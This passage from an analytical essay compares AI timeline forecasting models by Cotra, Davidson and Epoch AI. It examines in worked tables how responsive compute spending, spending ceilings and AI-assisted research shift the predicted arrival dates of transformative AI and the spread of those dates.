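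Two summaries of this literature attribute most of the change in arrival dates to AI speeding up research. Astral Codex Ten describes Davidson's addition as a term for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) says that Davidson's model and *GATE* kept the biological anchors method for the compute requirement and added the automation of AI research, which shortens timelines. Neither summary isolates the effect of wake-up on budgets.

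A rough estimate suggests that bigger training budgets explain only a small part of the change. Davidson, like Cotra, expected the largest training run to cost about $4 billion in 2030. His model then keeps the largest run's share of the world's chips constant until wake-up. If wake-up comes in 2035 and world spending on compute grows 12% a year until then, the largest run costs about $7 billion in 2035, less than half of the $16 billion in Cotra's schedule, where the cost doubles every 2.5 years. In 2040 it costs about $220 billion if the share had room to grow 10-fold, or about $930 billion if it had room to grow 100-fold, compared with $64 billion in Cotra's schedule.

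Davidson's budget in 2040 is therefore 3 to 15 times as large as Cotra's, or 0.5 to 1.2 OOMs larger. At the pace of Cotra's model, that difference brings arrival forward by one and a half to just over three years. In the earlier comparison, wake-up brought arrival forward by two to five years because both models started from the same budget. In the dated version, part of the surge only makes up for slower growth before wake-up, whereas spending in Cotra's schedule rises throughout in anticipation of AI's value.

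### Separating spending from faster research

Davidson did run his model with and without one of its feedbacks. The *Takeoff speeds report* compares the time from 20% to 100% automation of economic tasks when AI helps with production and research and when it doesn't:

| Scenario | Years with AI's help | Years without it |
|---|---|---|
| Short timelines, best guess | 3.7 | 16.5 |
| Medium timelines, best guess | 5.0 | 14.0 |
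| Long timelines, best guess | 15.7 | 63.6 |
| Medium timelines, aggressive | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Medium timelines, conservative | 27.0 | 46.5 |

Davidson estimates that AI's help makes the crossing about 2.5 times as fast overall. The comparison is with a version of his model that removes AI's contributions to chip research, software research and economic growth together. Because economic growth feeds into chip spending in the model, that version loses part of the spending feedback. It keeps the largest part, the jump in spending at wake-up.

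The medium scenario takes 14 years, which is longer than the six to nine years calculated above for a gap of 4 OOMs. One likely reason is that wake-up happens when AI can do 6% of tasks, so the largest run has already used some of its room to grow by the time AI can do 20%. The model also counts a task as automated only when there is enough compute to replace everyone who does it. The gap in that scenario may also be wider than 4 OOMs.

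To separate the two effects properly, a modeller needs four runs: neither feedback, spending only, faster research only, and both. Suppose the growth of effective compute starts at Cotra's 84% a year, that wake-up adds 69 points, and that AI's help with research adds an average of 80 points. (The 80 is an assumption, chosen to bring the time with both feedbacks close to the median of 3.6 years in Davidson's simulations.)

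| | Spending stays on Cotra's path | Spending jumps at wake-up |
|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't help with research | 11.0 years | 6.0 years |
| AI helps with research | 5.6 years | 4.0 years |

The jump in spending brings arrival forward by five years if AI doesn't help with research and by less than two if it does. The two feedbacks overlap, because faster research leaves less time for bigger budgets to make a difference. Neither number is the true contribution of spending, since the measured effect depends on whether the model already includes research automation.

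The website for Davidson's model includes a parameter importance analysis, which Epoch AI itself calls superficial. If such an analysis changes one input at a time, it can show which growth rate matters most, but not how much the effects of two inputs overlap.

*GATE* is harder to use for this purpose because its planner chooses spending and research budgets together. None of the three add-ons in Epoch AI's documentation overview holds spending on a fixed path while the rest of the model runs.

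As a rough indication of scale, the planner would have bought three to five times as much new compute in 2025, its first year, as the largest cloud companies did. That difference of 0.5 to 0.7 orders of magnitude equals about six to eight months of growth in effective compute at the recent pace. The advantage could grow if the planner kept outspending real companies, and its larger research budgets would add to it.

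### When the spending rule matters

Feedback has little time to work if the requirement is close. At 140% growth in efficiency and a two-year doubling of spending, a gap of 1 OOM closes in 1.3 years, before a developer could order and install a large amount of extra compute. Even over 4 OOMs, if spending stays on the two-year doubling path for two years before responding to AI, the time saved falls from 0.7 years to 0.4 when *x* is 0.3, and from 2.0 years to 1.2 when *x* is 0.5.

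A wider gap leaves more time for the response to build up, but spending is then more likely to reach its ceiling. The largest run could grow about 700-fold before it cost 1% of US GDP. Suppose the gap is 8 OOMs and *x* is 0.5:

| Ceiling on the largest run | Years to close 8 OOMs |
|---|---|
| 0.1% of US GDP | 9.9 |
| 1% of US GDP | 8.3 |
| 10% of US GDP | 6.7 |

If spending doubles every two years regardless of AI progress, arrival takes 10.5 years, and spending stays below even the lowest of these ceilings. With the lowest ceiling, strong feedback brings arrival forward by only about six months, although spending initially quadruples every year. Raising the ceiling tenfold brings arrival forward by more than a year and a half.

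Fixed and responsive spending schedules give the same budgets once both have reached the same ceiling. Cotra's 2.5-year doubling schedule reaches 1% of US GDP in about 2047. If enthusiasm about AI took spending to that ceiling by 2035, the 2035 budget would be 20 times larger, and the model would give 2035 the probability it now gives late 2038. But budgets from 2047 onwards would be unchanged, so the probability of transformative AI by 2050 would still be 47%, and the median of about 2050 would barely move.

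A faster climb to the same spending ceiling therefore changes only the early part of Cotra's distribution. Faster spending growth brings her median forward only if the model also raises the ceiling or lets research budgets improve chips and algorithms. Slower growth can still delay the median substantially. The tournament forecasters' spending path stays far below the ceiling all century, which is one reason it gives a date around 2090.

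Spending also matters less if AI can improve its own algorithms on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson puts the probability of such a software-only singularity at about 65%, and guesses that it would add 2 to 3 orders of magnitude before progress slowed. He would have said about 85%, but he lowered the estimate because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms and because some past progress came from adapting algorithms to larger machines.

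His estimate applies to a world where AI can already do all software research, so it affects the arrival date only if software research is automated before the other tasks. Suppose it is, and software supplies the last 2 of the 4 OOMs almost immediately. The spending rule then affects only the first 2 OOMs, and the saving from an *x* of 0.5 falls from two years to one. However, if better algorithms require more compute for experiments, software progress still depends on spending, and feedback regains most of its importance.

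A long takeoff can also go with an earlier arrival. Davidson notes that, for a fixed AGI requirement, a faster takeoff means a later AGI, because weaker systems do less to speed up development along the way. Early wake-up similarly brings AGI forward but lengthens takeoff, because developers use up some of their room for larger training runs before takeoff begins. A modeller who looks only at the length of takeoff could conclude that early spending hardly matters, or even does harm, when it has brought AGI forward by several years.

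### How feedback spreads the dates

When a model treats spending and algorithmic progress as independent trends, budgets can grow rapidly even if algorithms improve slowly. With feedback, slower algorithmic progress also reduces spending. A one-point change in the combined growth of chips and algorithms changes the growth of effective compute by one point under a fixed rule, by 1.4 points when *x* is 0.3, and by 2 points when *x* is 0.5.

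The feedback changes late arrival dates more than early ones. The table compares *x* = 0.3 with a fixed path for three possible rates of efficiency growth: 70%, 140% and 210% a year. Spending on the fixed path grows 1.8-fold a year, so that the two rules agree in the middle case. The gap is again 4 OOMs.

| Growth in efficiency | Fixed spending path | *x* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 7.1 years | 9.2 years |
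| 140% | 4.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 210% | 3.4 years | 3.1 years |

The feedback makes the early date about four months earlier and the late date more than two years later. If the three cases are equally likely, the median is the same under both rules, but the average wait is about seven months longer with feedback.

A rule that lets spending fall lengthens the late tail further. In the slow case, if disappointed investors halve the training budget over three years before it resumes growing in line with effective compute, the gap takes 10.8 years to close instead of 9.2. Letting investors raise *x* in response to good news also widens the early tail. In the fast case, an *x* of 0.5 would close the gap in 2.2 years.

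Fixed schedules can make a forecast look more certain than it should. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for inputs such as the price of compute and algorithmic efficiency, instead of distributions that change over time. Drawing each input from its own distribution fixes only part of the problem. If the draws are independent, the simulation produces too few worlds where algorithmic progress and funding both stall or both accelerate.

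Davidson's simulations include some of this dependence, because faster progress in AI brings wake-up forward and raises economic output. In the 2023 results, 1% of the draws had AGI arriving by early 2025, which didn't happen, and 11% didn't reach full automation by 2100. Spending on chips never falls in these simulations, so the late tail must come from high compute requirements and slow progress. Adding the possibility of a bust would make late dates more likely, even if every other input stayed the same.
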